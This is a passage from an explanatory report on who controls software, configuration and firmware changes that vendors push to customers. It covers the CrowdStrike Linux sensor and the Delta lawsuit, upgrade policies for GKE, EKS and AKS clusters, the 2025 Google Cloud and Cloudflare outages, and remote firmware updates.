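Most AI clusters and most of the servers behind large websites run Linux. The July 2024 outage did not affect Linux machines, but their security agents also get content from a vendor's cloud.

Administrators usually install the Falcon sensor on Linux as an ordinary software package and run it as a background service. Kubernetes runs containers, or packaged programs, across a cluster of machines called nodes. According to the study notes, the recommended way to install the sensor on such a cluster is with a DaemonSet, which runs one copy on every node. For managed services that don't give customers access to the nodes, CrowdStrike has a version that runs with the customer's containers.

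On Linux, the sensor can observe the system through a kernel module, which is code loaded into the kernel much as a driver is loaded into Windows. It can also use eBPF, a Linux feature that checks small programs for safety and then runs them inside the kernel. eBPF has given vendors on Linux a partial alternative to kernel modules for years.

Customers can control the Linux sensor program in much the same way as the Windows one. An example in CrowdStrike's automation documentation sets a group of Linux machines to N-1 and schedules their updates by time zone, weekday and hour. Content updates are harder to hold back. According to the study notes, the sensor operations category includes information about Linux kernel updates, and a sensor on an unsupported kernel enters Reduced Functionality Mode. An operator that pauses this category and then upgrades the kernel across a cluster may lose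 part of its monitoring on every node, and may not notice because nothing crashes.

Crashes happen on Linux too. In June 2024, a month before the Windows outage, Red Hat warned customers that CrowdStrike's sensor process could crash machines that started on a particular kernel version in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.4. Red Hat has also documented a crash inside CrowdStrike's kernel module. The June problem appeared with a new kernel, which the operator installs, so testing that kernel on a few nodes first had a good chance of exposing it. Repair could be slower on Linux than on Windows today, because CrowdStrike describes self-recovery only for its Windows and macOS sensors.

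### Delta v. CrowdStrike

Before these controls existed, Delta Air Lines believed it had already declined automatic updates. It cancelled about 7,000 flights during the outage and its aftermath, and sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024. Delta estimated the cost at $550 million, less $50 million saved on fuel (Stempel, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*).

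Delta says the July update reached its computers despite its "election not to receive automatic updates", according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. Delta calls this computer trespass, or unauthorised access. It also accuses CrowdStrike of gross negligence for sending out an update that a test on one computer would have shown to be faulty.

The trespass claim may depend on which updates Delta had declined. If Delta had used the setting for sensor versions, CrowdStrike could argue that it respected the choice and that the choice never applied to channel files. Delta could reply that a customer who turns off automatic updates reasonably expects not to get any. According to the aviation news service ch-aviation, CrowdStrike maintains that the subscription agreement authorised it to access and update Delta's systems.

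CrowdStrike also disputes how much of the damage it caused. Its lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, asked why other airlines recovered so much faster than Delta, according to Fortune (2024), and put the company's liability at under $10 million. CrowdStrike and Microsoft have both blamed Delta's long recovery on its outdated systems and its refusal of help. On 25 October 2024, CrowdStrike filed its own suit, claiming that Delta's negligence caused the excessive cancellations, the magazine Security Management reported.

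On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed Delta's gross negligence and trespass claims against CrowdStrike to go forward. She also allowed a narrower fraud claim, that CrowdStrike had falsely promised not to put an "unauthorized back door" into Delta's computers. She rejected fraud claims about statements CrowdStrike made before the companies signed their agreement in June 2022. Delta had already withdrawn its product liability claim and its claim under Georgia's consumer protection law.

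At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether the law could offer a remedy. Georgia's test is especially generous to plaintiffs, because a court cannot dismiss a complaint unless it is certain that no claim could succeed, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. Ellerbe therefore did not find that Delta had opted out of the update, that CrowdStrike had been grossly negligent or that it had trespassed. She did accept that a vendor which knowingly pushes an update against a customer's stated choice could be liable for computer trespass in Georgia, although judges elsewhere are free to disagree.

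Delta might recover little money even if it wins. The 2022 agreement limits each side's liability and excludes indirect losses, and Delta's general arguments for recovering more did not persuade Ellerbe. Carlinsky expects any damages to stay in the single-digit millions. Transportation Today's report interprets the ruling the same way, which explains why its headline is much gloomier for Delta than Stempel's. The ruling awarded no damages and sent the case towards discovery, where each side must produce evidence, and then trial.

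Two later decisions concern the outage but leave Delta's claims open. On 20 May 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2026) upheld a lower court's decision in CrowdStrike's favour in a Texas case brought by other plaintiffs. It gave no reasons, so the decision offers Delta's judge little guidance. The US government has also closed its investigation of Delta's 2024 disruption, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*. Neither decision establishes what Delta's choice to decline automatic updates covered, which is the question that matters most to other operators.

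## Who decides when a managed Kubernetes cluster is upgraded?

The customer decides, up to a deadline that the provider sets. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all let customers keep a cluster on one Kubernetes version for a year or more, but may upgrade it without permission once support for that version ends. Customers have much less control over the smaller changes that providers make within a version, and Amazon documents no way to delay them.

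### What the provider runs and what the customer runs

A customer tells Kubernetes what should be running, such as six copies of a web server. The control plane finds nodes with room for them, starts them and replaces any that fail. Each copy runs in a pod, the smallest unit that Kubernetes places on a node. The control plane includes the API server, which receives all instructions, and a database, usually etcd, which records the state of the cluster.

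In a managed service, the provider runs the control plane and the customer rents the nodes. Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), Amazon's EKS and Microsoft's AKS all work this way. In Google's Autopilot mode and Amazon's Auto Mode, the provider manages the nodes too.

In Kubernetes 1.33.4, 33 is the minor version and 4 is the patch. The Kubernetes project releases a new minor version about every four months, which may remove features that older programs use. Patches come more often, sometimes weekly, and fix bugs and security holes. Cloud providers add their own settings and components and release numbered builds, such as Amazon's eks.41, which contains Kubernetes 1.33.13. A customer who keeps a cluster on 1.33 has therefore pinned only the minor version, not the patch or build.

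The control plane and the nodes can run different versions of Kubernetes, which is called version skew. Nodes must not be newer than the control plane, but they can be up to two minor versions older on Google's service and three on Amazon's and Microsoft's. A customer can leave its nodes unchanged through two or three minor upgrades of the control plane, but then has to upgrade them.

### Google

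GKE installs patches as often as every week and minor versions about three times a year. Customers cannot switch off control-plane upgrades, but they can block all upgrades for up to 90 days with the maintenance exclusions described earlier. Two narrower kinds of exclusion can last until the version's support ends. One blocks only minor upgrades, and the other also blocks all node upgrades. Control-plane patches continue under both.

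Google Cloud supports a minor version for 14 months, or about 24 if the customer joins its Extended channel. In an emergency, a customer can use the 90-day block on upgrades to stay on an unsupported version a little longer.

Exclusions do not block every change. Google reserves the right to override them for critical security holes, and may also upgrade a cluster that keeps switching between running and broken. According to Google Cloud, control plane repairs and maintenance on the physical machines underneath the nodes also continue during an exclusion. Exclusions apply only to existing nodes, so nodes that GKE creates automatically may run a newer version than the ones the customer has held back.

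GKE customers with several clusters can stage upgrades through rollout sequencing. They put the clusters into groups, such as testing and production, and set a soak time, Google's term for bake time. GKE upgrades the first group, waits for the soak time, and then upgrades the next. However, the smallest possible canary for a control-plane change is a whole cluster. A firm with one large training cluster therefore has to build a second one to test on, and a small, cheap cluster may not reveal faults that appear only under heavy load.

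For minor upgrades to 1.33 or later, Google Cloud also offers a two-step method that lets a customer test and reverse the change on the cluster itself:

1. Google installs the new control-plane program, which for now imitates the old version. Programs can still use features that the new version removes.
2. The customer watches for problems during a soak period. It lasts 24 hours for an automatic upgrade, or between 6 hours and 7 days if the customer started the upgrade. The customer can roll back at any point in this period.
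3. Google turns off the imitation. The new features become available, the removed ones stop working, and the customer can no longer return to the old minor version.

The soak period helps find bugs in the new program, but it cannot reveal everything that will break when the old features are removed, because they are still available. Those failures appear in step 3, when rollback is no longer possible. Google reduces the risk by pausing automatic upgrades when it detects that a cluster uses a feature due for removal. Automatic upgrades use the two-step method only on clusters outside a rollout sequence, so a customer that chooses sequencing gives up this chance to roll back.

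Patches are easier to reverse. A customer can return the control plane to an earlier patch of the same minor version if Google still offers it, and should set an exclusion first so that GKE does not upgrade it again.

### Amazon

Amazon leaves the timing of minor upgrades to the customer for up to 26 months. AWS's *Understand the Kubernetes version lifecycle on EKS* gives these dates for version 1.33:

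| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 23 April 2025 | The Kubernetes project releases 1.33 |
| 29 May 2025 | Amazon offers it, and 14 months of standard support begin |
| 29 July 2026 | Standard support ends, and 12 months of extended support begin at extra cost |
| 29 July 2027 | Extended support ends, and Amazon may upgrade the control plane at any time |

In early December 2026, a cluster on Kubernetes 1.33 can stay on that version for almost eight more months if its owner has extended support switched on. According to AWS's *Add flexibility to plan Kubernetes version upgrades by enabling EKS extended support*, the setting is off by default for clusters created through the AWS website and on for all others. A firm that created its cluster on the website and never changed the setting became subject to an automatic upgrade in July 2026, a year earlier than it would have with extended support.

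Amazon announces the end of standard support at least 60 days ahead. But it doesn't tell customers when it will force an upgrade after extended support ends, or notify them before the upgrade starts. The upgrade changes the control plane and may also update Auto Mode nodes. Other nodes stay on the old version until the customer replaces them.

Suppose a firm ignores its 1.33 cluster entirely. Amazon moves the control plane to 1.34 some time after 29 July 2027. It upgrades the control plane again after extended support ends for 1.34 on 2 December 2027, for 1.35 on 27 March 2028 and, according to endoflife.date's *Amazon EKS*, for 1.36 on 2 August 2028. The last of these upgrades takes the control plane to 1.37 and leaves the 1.33 nodes four minor versions behind, one more than the Kubernetes project tests. The forced upgrades come about every four months, as often as new versions are released,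 so by waiting the firm has postponed its upgrades without reducing their number and has lost the chance to choose their dates.

Amazon introduced control-plane rollback for EKS in July 2026, as InfoQ's *Amazon EKS Adds Kubernetes Version Rollback Within 7 Days of an Upgrade* (2026) reported. Customers have seven days after an upgrade to go back one minor version, and they have to roll back any nodes on the newer version first. AWS's *Roll back a cluster to a previous Kubernetes version* excludes the forced upgrade at the end of extended support, which gives customers a strong reason to upgrade before that deadline.

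Amazon decides when an EKS cluster is updated within a Kubernetes minor version. AWS's *View Amazon EKS platform versions for each Kubernetes version* explains that Amazon automatically moves every existing cluster to the latest build, including its Kubernetes patch, and describes no setting to postpone this. Rolling back to an earlier minor version doesn't avoid these updates, because the cluster then gets the latest build of that version.

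Amazon releases builds gradually and discards some before any customer sees them. It says new builds do not break anything or interrupt service, but it also says on the same page that it had to disable some builds from June 2024 because they were unstable, so it sometimes misses this aim. A customer can get a little warning by creating a small new cluster, because new clusters always start on the latest build. If that build is bad, the customer can report it but cannot keep it off their other clusters.

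### Azure

Microsoft's default gives customers the most control. Automatic upgrades are off unless the customer turns them on, so the customer decides when to install both patches and minor versions. Microsoft supports each minor version for a year and sells long-term support for a second year. Version 1.33 left ordinary support in June 2026 and has long-term support until June 2027.

Without long-term support, a cluster can keep running for a while on the version just older than the three that Microsoft fully supports, but it gets no Kubernetes security patches. According to Microsoft's *Automatically upgrade an Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) cluster*, Microsoft upgrades such a cluster to the oldest fully supported version just before the next release would leave it further behind. For example, a 1.33 cluster would move to 1.34 shortly before 1.37 arrives. Microsoft's page on supported versions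 describes a different process, in which the company first contacts owners of very old, insecure clusters and upgrades the clusters only if the owners do nothing. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, so a cautious operator should plan for the earlier upgrade.

Microsoft also releases weekly updates to its own AKS components, including the API server, etcd and add-ons. Customers can schedule these updates and block certain dates, which gives them more control than Amazon offers over its builds. But Microsoft's *Use planned maintenance to schedule and control upgrades* describes the schedule as "best effort" and allows urgent maintenance on blocked dates.

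Customers cannot downgrade an AKS control plane. They can return a group of nodes to its previous Kubernetes version and disk image, a feature that became generally available in August 2026, according to Microsoft's *Release Notes* (2026).

### The five questions for a control plane

| Question | Google | Amazon | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the operator get notice? | Yes, through notifications and release notes | Of the end of support, but not of the forced upgrade | Yes, at least 30 days before Microsoft removes a minor version |
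| Can it try the change on a subset? | Yes, on separate clusters | Minor versions yes; builds only on a new cluster | Minor versions yes; weekly releases partly, by scheduling clusters for different days |
| Can it delay the change? | Minor versions until support ends; patches for 90 days | Minor versions for up to 26 months; builds no | Minor versions for a year, or two with long-term support; weekly releases by schedule |
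| Can it refuse the change? | No | No | Individual patches yes; otherwise no |
| Can it reverse the change? | Minor versions during the soak period; patches if the old one is still available | Minor versions for seven days, except after extended support ends; builds no | No |

The provider enforces all of these controls. The control plane is part of the provider's service, so the customer cannot add its own check to hold back upgrades. An operator that wants one has to run Kubernetes itself.

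### A 120-day training run

Suppose a firm trains an AI model from 1 March to 28 June 2026 on 64 GPU nodes that it manages itself in a GKE cluster. To keep the cluster unchanged, it blocks all upgrades for the maximum of 90 days, until the end of 29 May. Google requires the cluster to be open to maintenance for at least 48 hours in any 92-day period, so a second block cannot start until 1 June. On 30 and 31 May, Google may upgrade both the control plane and the nodes, with four weeks of training left.

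The firm can close most of this gap by adding an exclusion for minor and node upgrades that covers all 120 days, as long as the version remains in support throughout. When exclusions overlap, an upgrade must wait if any of them blocks it. The only routine upgrade that could still happen is a control-plane patch on 30 or 31 May.

That patch should not interrupt the training. The nodes stay available while Google upgrades the control plane, so pods already running on them keep running. A regional cluster has several copies of the control plane, and Google upgrades them one at a time. A zonal cluster has only one copy, so for a few minutes nobody can start new work or change anything. The main danger is a node failing in those minutes, because Kubernetes could not start a replacement pod until the control plane came back.

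Replacing the nodes is much more disruptive. GKE stops placing new pods on an old node, tries to move the existing ones elsewhere, and deletes the node. A customer can set a disruption budget, which specifies how many copies of a program must keep running, but by default Google respects it for only an hour. After that it deletes the pods, even if the budget allows no interruptions.

A website with six copies of its server can easily lose one for a few minutes, but the nodes in a large training job usually all work in step on the same model. If one node stops, the whole job stops and restarts from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of its progress.

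Suppose the firm saves a checkpoint every hour and needs 15 minutes to restart. It would then lose an average of 45 minutes per interruption, including half an hour of work and the restart. If GKE replaced the 64 nodes one by one and each replacement stopped the job, the firm would lose 48 hours. If GKE replaced them all together, the firm might lose little more than the time of one restart. So gradual replacement, which protects a website, can waste the most time for a training job. If the firm's program saved a checkpoint whenever Kubernetes signaled it to stop, one-by-one replacement would lose about 16 hours, nearly all of it in restarts.

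Even a perfect set of GKE exclusions cannot guarantee 120 uninterrupted days, because exclusions do not apply to maintenance on the physical hosts. During that maintenance, Google can usually move virtual machines to another host while they run, but not those with GPUs or TPUs, Google's own AI chips. For some machine types, the customer can see in advance that host maintenance is due and start it at a convenient time, such as just after a checkpoint.

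On Amazon's service, the same firm could keep its nodes unchanged but could not block control-plane builds. Amazon released eight builds for version 1.33 during those 120 days, and the Kubernetes patch version in them rose from 1.33.7 to 1.33.13. Amazon rolled out each build gradually, so a particular cluster may have received it some time after release. The builds should not have stopped a running job, although Amazon could have made a mistake in any of them.

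On Azure there would have been about 17 weekly releases, which the firm could schedule but perhaps not avoid. Leaving the nodes unchanged is also risky there. In July 2026, Microsoft's *Release Notes* (2026) told customers with certain NVIDIA A10 machines to check that their node images were recent enough for updated GPU drivers on the hosts. Nodes with older images could become incompatible because Microsoft had updated the host drivers, even though the customers had changed nothing.

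Administrators can also interrupt a job by accident. On AKS clusters running Kubernetes 1.37 or later, Azure immediately reinstalls the nodes when an administrator changes how staff log in to them, unless the customer has set a policy to block or schedule the reinstall.

### The security argument and a customer's complaint

AWS gives the clearest defence of forced upgrades. After about a year, the Kubernetes project stops issuing security patches for a version and discourages people from reporting vulnerabilities in it. A flaw that exists only in the old version may therefore never become public, and customers would have no patch if attackers found it. This is a good reason to have a deadline, but it doesn't determine the date, because providers write or adapt patches themselves for about another year and could presumably continue for longer if they were willing to pay for the work.

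The argument is weaker when a provider upgrades a version that is still supported. In a Google forum post, *Unintended force GKE cluster Control plane upgrade before EoL*, ryotahashimoto complained that Google had upgraded a control plane before its version reached end of life. The cluster was not in any release channel, the setting that determines how early a GKE cluster gets new versions. The poster had understood from the documentation that such an early upgrade should not happen, and wanted to choose when to upgrade.

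The replies explained that clusters without a channel follow the same automatic upgrades as the Stable channel. To stay on a minor version until the end of its life, the customer should have joined Stable and blocked minor upgrades there. The only exclusion available for a whole cluster outside a channel is the 90-day one. So a customer who stays out of Google's channels to avoid automatic upgrades has less control over those upgrades. Google has since deprecated running clusters without a channel, which should make this mistake rarer.

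This is one customer's account and doesn't show how common such surprises are. But security cannot fully explain that upgrade, since Google could have patched the supported version the customer already had. The customer could have prevented the upgrade with the right settings, though Google could have made them much easier to find.

Security doesn't explain why Amazon gives no upgrade dates either. Amazon says it cannot give a time because it upgrades expired clusters gradually. Gradual upgrades are sensible, but Amazon could still warn each customer a day or two before upgrading that customer's cluster. A firm in the middle of a training run could then save its work and have someone on duty.

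## What happens when a cloud provider changes its own shared services?

A cloud provider can change its shared services for every customer within seconds, and customers usually cannot test, delay or refuse the change. They can keep a managed Kubernetes cluster on one version for a year or more, but they cannot choose a version of the underlying services that direct traffic and check permissions and usage limits. In 2025, faulty changes to such services caused worldwide outages at Google Cloud, Cloudflare and Microsoft. Cloudflare now stages most of its changes, but it decides which customers get them first.

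### The checks behind every request

Suppose the example firm wants to start a virtual machine on Google Cloud. Its program sends a request to one of Google's APIs, the interfaces through which programs send instructions to a service. Google must first check that the sender has permission and that the firm is within its quota, the limit on how much of a resource it may use.

A Google program called Service Control is central to this checking. Each region runs its own copies, which read quotas and other policies from a database in that region. But Google manages quotas globally, so its databases copy each policy change to all regions almost instantly. A faulty policy change can therefore spread from Belgium to Singapore, even though the regions have separate machines.

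### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a customer's status page, reproduces Google's full incident report. It gives this sequence:

1. On 29 May, Google added a new quota check to Service Control and released the code region by region. Part of the new code ran only if a certain kind of policy change called for it. None did during the rollout, so the code caused no trouble.
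2. At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June (17:45 UTC), a policy change with blank fields entered the database.
3. Google's databases copied the change to every region within seconds.
4. In each region, Service Control read the policy and ran the untried code. The code tried to use a value from a blank field, and the program crashed.
5. Service Control restarted, read the same policy and crashed again, over and over.

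Google released the code region by region, which could only catch faults that appeared during the release. This fault could be triggered only by a policy that did not exist yet, so even waiting a month between regions would not have exposed it. By 12 June the defective code was running worldwide, and the data that triggered the fault was not released region by region. CrowdStrike had similarly combined slow program releases with instant data releases a year earlier.

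Google says it would have caught the problem in staging if the new code had been behind a feature flag. Such a flag turns on a feature for a few projects at a time, starting with Google's own. But this would have worked only if someone had also tried the new kind of policy while the flag was still off for most customers. If Google had finished turning the flag on for everyone by 11 June, the crash on 12 June would have been just as widespread.

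Google also promised to copy global data between regions gradually, leaving time to detect problems. This is the stronger remedy because it does not require anyone to have tested the right policy beforehand. Google's engineers were investigating within two minutes of the first crashes, so even a ten-minute pause after the first region would probably have confined the damage there.

Gradual copying, however, temporarily leaves regions holding different data, and Hochstein (2025) asks in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* whether this will cause a future Google outage. A short mismatch in quotas might mean only that a customer can start a machine in one region but not in another. A mismatch in permissions could be worse, since a dismissed employee might lose access in Iowa but still be able to delete files in Belgium. Google may therefore need shorter waits for some kinds of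 data than for others.

### The emergency switch and the slow recovery in Iowa

Google's engineers had included a "red button" in the new code, an emergency switch to turn off the part that was crashing. They found the cause within 10 minutes, had the switch ready after about 25 and finished applying it everywhere within 40. Smaller regions began to recover first.

The large us-central1 region in Iowa took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. So many copies of Service Control restarted together that their requests overloaded the database holding the policies. Service Control lacked the usual precaution, which is for each copy to wait a random time before trying again, and to wait longer after each failure. Spreading 1,000 queries randomly over a minute, for example, reduces the load from 1,000 at once to about 17 a second. Engineers had to restart the copies more slowly and send some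 of the traffic to other databases.

The main incident lasted three hours, according to Google's shorter summary, which Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025) preserves with the company's status updates. Some products took longer to recover. Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running AI models, did not fully recover until 18:18 Pacific time, about seven and a half hours after the incident began.

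According to the same summary, existing infrastructure, such as virtual machines already running, was not affected, so a training job could probably keep computing. But saving a checkpoint to Google Cloud Storage requires an API request, and Cloud Storage was among the affected products. If a node had failed, the firm might also have been unable to start a replacement.

Customers had trouble finding out what was wrong. Google's status page depended on systems that were down, so the first notice appeared about an hour after the crashes began. The *Incident Review* from GitLab, another customer, records attempts to reach Google support before the page acknowledged the problem at 18:49. Some customers also ran their monitoring on Google Cloud, so they lost that too.

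Seen from outside Google, the outage affected services differently. The network-monitoring company ThousandEyes recorded steady "unauthorised" errors from Spotify but a mixture of timeouts, errors and normal responses from Fitbit. Its *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025) suggests that the bad data reached regions at different times. Google reported that the data was copied within seconds, and its account is more reliable on this point because Google could see its own databases. Copies of Service Control crashing and restarting at different moments could also produce the same uneven errors.

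### Cloudflare's outages in November and December 2025

Cloudflare's Bot Management service scores web requests by how likely they are to come from an automated program. Its scoring model uses a list of features, or traits of a request, and Cloudflare sent a new list to its whole network every few minutes. On 18 November 2025, engineers changed the permissions on a database, and the query that built the list began returning duplicates. The list normally had about 60 features, but according to Cloudflare (2025), the duplicates took it over the software's limit of 200. The newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software crashed, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.

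The engineers were applying the database change gradually, which made the fault harder to diagnose. Every five minutes the query ran on either a changed or an unchanged part of the database, so the network received sometimes a bad list and sometimes a good one, and kept failing and recovering. Staff suspected an attack. About three hours after the first errors, they replaced the list with an older one, and most traffic returned to normal.

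The outage on 5 December began while Cloudflare was gradually rolling out an urgent fix for a newly disclosed security flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. An internal testing tool did not work with the change, so engineers turned the tool off, using a system that updated all of Cloudflare's servers within seconds. This exposed a bug that had been in the older traffic software for years. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the affected customers accounted for about 28% of its web traffic and the outage lasted about 25 minutes.

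The engineers had turned off the testing tool with a "killswitch" that Cloudflare had used safely in earlier incidents, but never on a rule of this type, and this started an outage. Although Google's emergency switch ended an outage, such switches need testing as much as any other code.

The two versions of the traffic software failed differently. Customers on the newer version saw error pages in November but were unaffected in December. On the older version, the November fault gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots could also block people. In December, the older version returned error pages for customers using a particular set of security rules. Cloudflare was moving customers from the older version to the newer one at the time, so how each outage affected a customer depended partly on whether Cloudflare had moved them yet.

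### Old data, no check, or no access

A program that receives data it cannot use does not have to crash. It can fail in three more controlled ways:

| Behaviour | What the program does | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-stale | Keeps using the last good data | Bot Management uses yesterday's list | May miss new attacks or recent changes |
| Fail-open | Skips the check and allows the request | A quota check breaks, but Google still starts the machine | Lets through requests it should refuse |
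| Fail-closed | Refuses the request | A login service cannot confirm who someone is | Locks out legitimate users |

After June 2025, Google promised to split Service Control into separate parts that fail open. The separation is important because it would be reckless to let both quota checks and permission checks fail open. An error in a quota check might let a customer use too much computing power for an hour, while an error in a permission check could expose another customer's data.

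Cloudflare's login service, Access, fails closed. On the day of Google's outage, a storage system that Access relied on lost service from its outside cloud provider, and Access refused every login that required a person's identity. Hartman and Desai (2025), in *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025*, do not name the provider, but the timing and ThousandEyes' analysis suggest it was Google. They also describe a risk of failing open. To avoid blocking visitors, Cloudflare turned off some checks in Turnstile, its tool for telling people from bots. While those checks were off, an attacker could have reused a token, the proof that a visitor had passed the test.

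Falling back on the last good data ("fail-stale") is often the best choice when slightly old data is still safe to use. On 30 September 2026, gateways for ExpressRoute, Microsoft's service for private connections to Azure, reconnected automatically with their last good configurations. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), this was 79 minutes before engineers linked slow configuration work to an earlier performance change.

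### Cloudflare's remedy

Cloudflare announced on 1 May 2026 that it had finished the work that would have prevented both of its late-2025 outages. Its engineers can use Snapstone, the gradual release system described earlier, to release a data file like the one in November or a setting like the one in December.

Cloudflare says it also changed how its programs handle bad data. By its account, if Bot Management received an unreadable list now, it would keep using the old one, or let traffic through if it had no old one. A bad list would have to get past both the gradual release and this fallback to cause an outage like November's.

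The work itself caused an outage on 20 February 2026. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses to Cloudflare, which tells other networks to send it the traffic for those addresses. Engineers had automated the risky manual process of removing blocks that customers no longer wanted on Cloudflare, but a bug made the automated task treat every block as ready for removal. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) reports that the task withdrew about 1,100 blocks, a quarter of the total, before an engineer stopped it 50 minutes later. The other blocks were spared because the task worked through them gradually. No automatic health check stopped it, because Cloudflare was still building that protection.

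### Who goes first

Cloudflare has split Workers, its service for running customers' programs, into segments. One segment handles only free customers and gets changes first. Less critical segments get updates sooner and more often than the most critical ones. Cloudflare expects a faulty change to affect only a small share of free customers before the system reverses it.

This order is safer for paying customers, but Cloudflare describes no setting that lets them choose a later place in it. The example firm could keep a small test site on the free plan for early warning. This might help a little, but it would not test the paid features, and the next wave could arrive before anyone checked the site.

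### The five questions for a shared service

For Google's policy change in June 2025, the answer to all five questions was no, and customers could refuse the change only by not using Google Cloud. Cloudflare's remedy makes a bad change much less likely to reach any particular customer, but it does not let customers control the change.

Customers can sometimes repair the effects. In February 2026, some restored their addresses through Cloudflare's dashboard, but about 300 address blocks could not be restored that way because a software bug had also removed their settings. Laravel (2026) could not use the dashboard fix because only Cloudflare could unlock its addresses. Its cloud hosting service was unreachable, although its own servers and databases worked normally throughout.

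A provider's response to an outage can also take control away from customers. InfoQ (2025) reported that a faulty configuration change in October 2025 disrupted Azure Front Door, Microsoft's service for delivering websites and directing their traffic, for nearly nine hours. Microsoft then blocked configuration changes from 29 October to 5 November while it added safeguards. This reduced the risk of another outage, but customers had to wait up to a week to change their own settings.

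Customers would benefit from being able to choose how a service fails. A bank might want its website to go offline if a security check stops working, while a newspaper might prefer to stay online without the check. In December 2025, Cloudflare said some services would probably offer this choice. Its May 2026 account of the finished work does not mention the option.

### What a second region or provider buys

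A second region protects well against physical faults. On 20 October 2026, a power failure hit a data centre hosting one zone of Google Cloud's London region (Google Cloud, 2026). *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists drone strikes that damaged AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March, after which customers had to move their work to other sites.

A second region protects against local faults, but not against a fault that the provider copies to every region. Suppose local faults take each of two regions offline for nine hours a year, at unrelated times, and a global fault takes both offline for another three. A firm using one region loses about 12 hours a year. A firm that can switch instantly between the two loses the three global hours, plus about half a minute when both regions have local faults at once.

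A second provider can also cover global faults if it does not depend on the first. On 12 June 2025, all requests to Workers AI, Cloudflare's service for running AI models, failed because the service relied on the same storage system as Access. A firm that ran its models on Vertex AI with Workers AI as a backup could have lost both at once.

Keeping data consistent across two providers is also hard. Cloudflare's storage system originally saved everything with two outside providers and could keep running when one failed. But the copies sometimes differed, and the providers had different limits and ways of working. Robinson and Trautmann explain in *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance* that Cloudflare dropped one provider earlier in 2025 as a temporary simplification, knowing that this increased the risk. When the remaining provider failed in June, Cloudflare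 could not simply switch back, because it had removed the old infrastructure and the code was out of date.

Cloudflare then built a second store on its own machines. The system now sends each write to both stores and continues as soon as one confirms it. Background programs look for differences and copy the newer value across. After a deletion, the system keeps a marker until both stores have it, because a program that finds an item in only one store might otherwise restore it to the other. During testing, engineers found that customers could save a value and then read back the old one, so they paused part of the rollout to fix this.

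Few firms need anything this elaborate. A website that rarely changes can keep a copy elsewhere cheaply, while a shop that takes orders through two providers must avoid selling the same item twice. In either case, the firm should regularly send some real traffic to the second provider to check that the backup still works.

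## Can a vendor change firmware remotely, and can the owner refuse or undo it?

A vendor can change firmware remotely if the device takes updates from the vendor's cloud or sits in the vendor's own data centre. An owner who installs firmware by hand can refuse a new version for as long as the hardware lasts. Cisco's cloud-managed network equipment lets customers postpone an upgrade by a month at a time, and Microsoft lets customers who rent a whole Azure server postpone one for up to 35 days. Amazon changes much of its servers' firmware without giving customers a choice. Undoing an update is often harder than refusing it, because a processor may reject older firmware and other organisations may stop accepting a machine that runs it.

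### Where a server keeps its firmware

A server contains several small computers besides its main processor, and most of them run firmware of their own.

| Part | What its firmware does |
|---|---|
| Main board | The BIOS, or its successor UEFI, starts the hardware and then the operating system |
| Management controller | Lets staff restart, monitor and reinstall the server remotely, even when the main processor is off |
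| Processor | Microcode, a layer of instructions inside the chip, controls how it carries out some operations |
| GPU | Starts the chip and manages its power and clock speed |
| Network card | Moves data between the server and the network |
| Drives | Maps data to places on the drive and works around worn areas |

These parts may come from six different companies, so an owner can have quite different control over each of them.

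### Signing, delivery and activation

Suppose the maker of a server's main board releases a new BIOS:

1. The maker computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a private key that only the maker holds.
2. The file reaches the server through an administrator's download, the vendor's cloud or a cloud provider's internal network.
3. The server checks the signature with a matching public key, which the maker installed at the factory. If anyone has altered the file, the check fails and the old BIOS stays.
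4. The server writes the new BIOS to a memory chip on the board and starts using it after a restart.

A valid signature shows who made the file and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the file works, so a faulty signed update installs as easily as a good one. Signing also prevents owners from repairing the firmware themselves, because only the vendor can sign the repaired version.

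Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists some microcode fixes that take effect while the machine is running and others that need a new BIOS and a restart. Operators who decide when the machine restarts can use the restart to control the update, but they have no such chance with a live update.

### Firmware that the owner installs

Intel writes microcode fixes, but the server's maker builds them into a BIOS package. Intel tells owners to get the latest BIOS from that maker. There is no deadline, so an administrator can try the package on one server, wait a month and then install it on the rest.

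The owner can choose when to install a fix, but only after the maker releases it. SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, an older study of flaws in an Intel security feature, found that makers took almost two months to release BIOS fixes after a flaw became public. Some products got the fix before the announcement, while others got it several months later or never.

Firmware can also change without anyone installing a BIOS update. An operating system can load newer microcode each time it starts, and both Windows and the main Linux distributions deliver microcode with their ordinary updates. Drivers for some GPUs and network cards load firmware in the same way. So a firm that accepts every operating system update is changing some of its firmware, even if it never updates its BIOS.

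### Network equipment managed from Cisco's cloud

Customers manage Cisco's Meraki switches, Wi-Fi access points and firewalls through a website called the dashboard. Cisco's product teams schedule automatic firmware upgrades "at their discretion", according to the company's *Managing Meraki Firmware Upgrades for Managed Services*.

Administrators can move an upgrade by up to a month at a time, and Cisco Meraki's *Managing Firmware Upgrades* gives no limit on how often they may do this. They can also cancel an upgrade, but they cannot turn scheduling off. A cancellation lasts until someone schedules the upgrade again or Cisco releases a mandatory one. The "Ignore" option does not stop Cisco from scheduling later upgrades. So a customer can probably put off routine upgrades for a long time if an administrator keeps reading the emails and acting on them.

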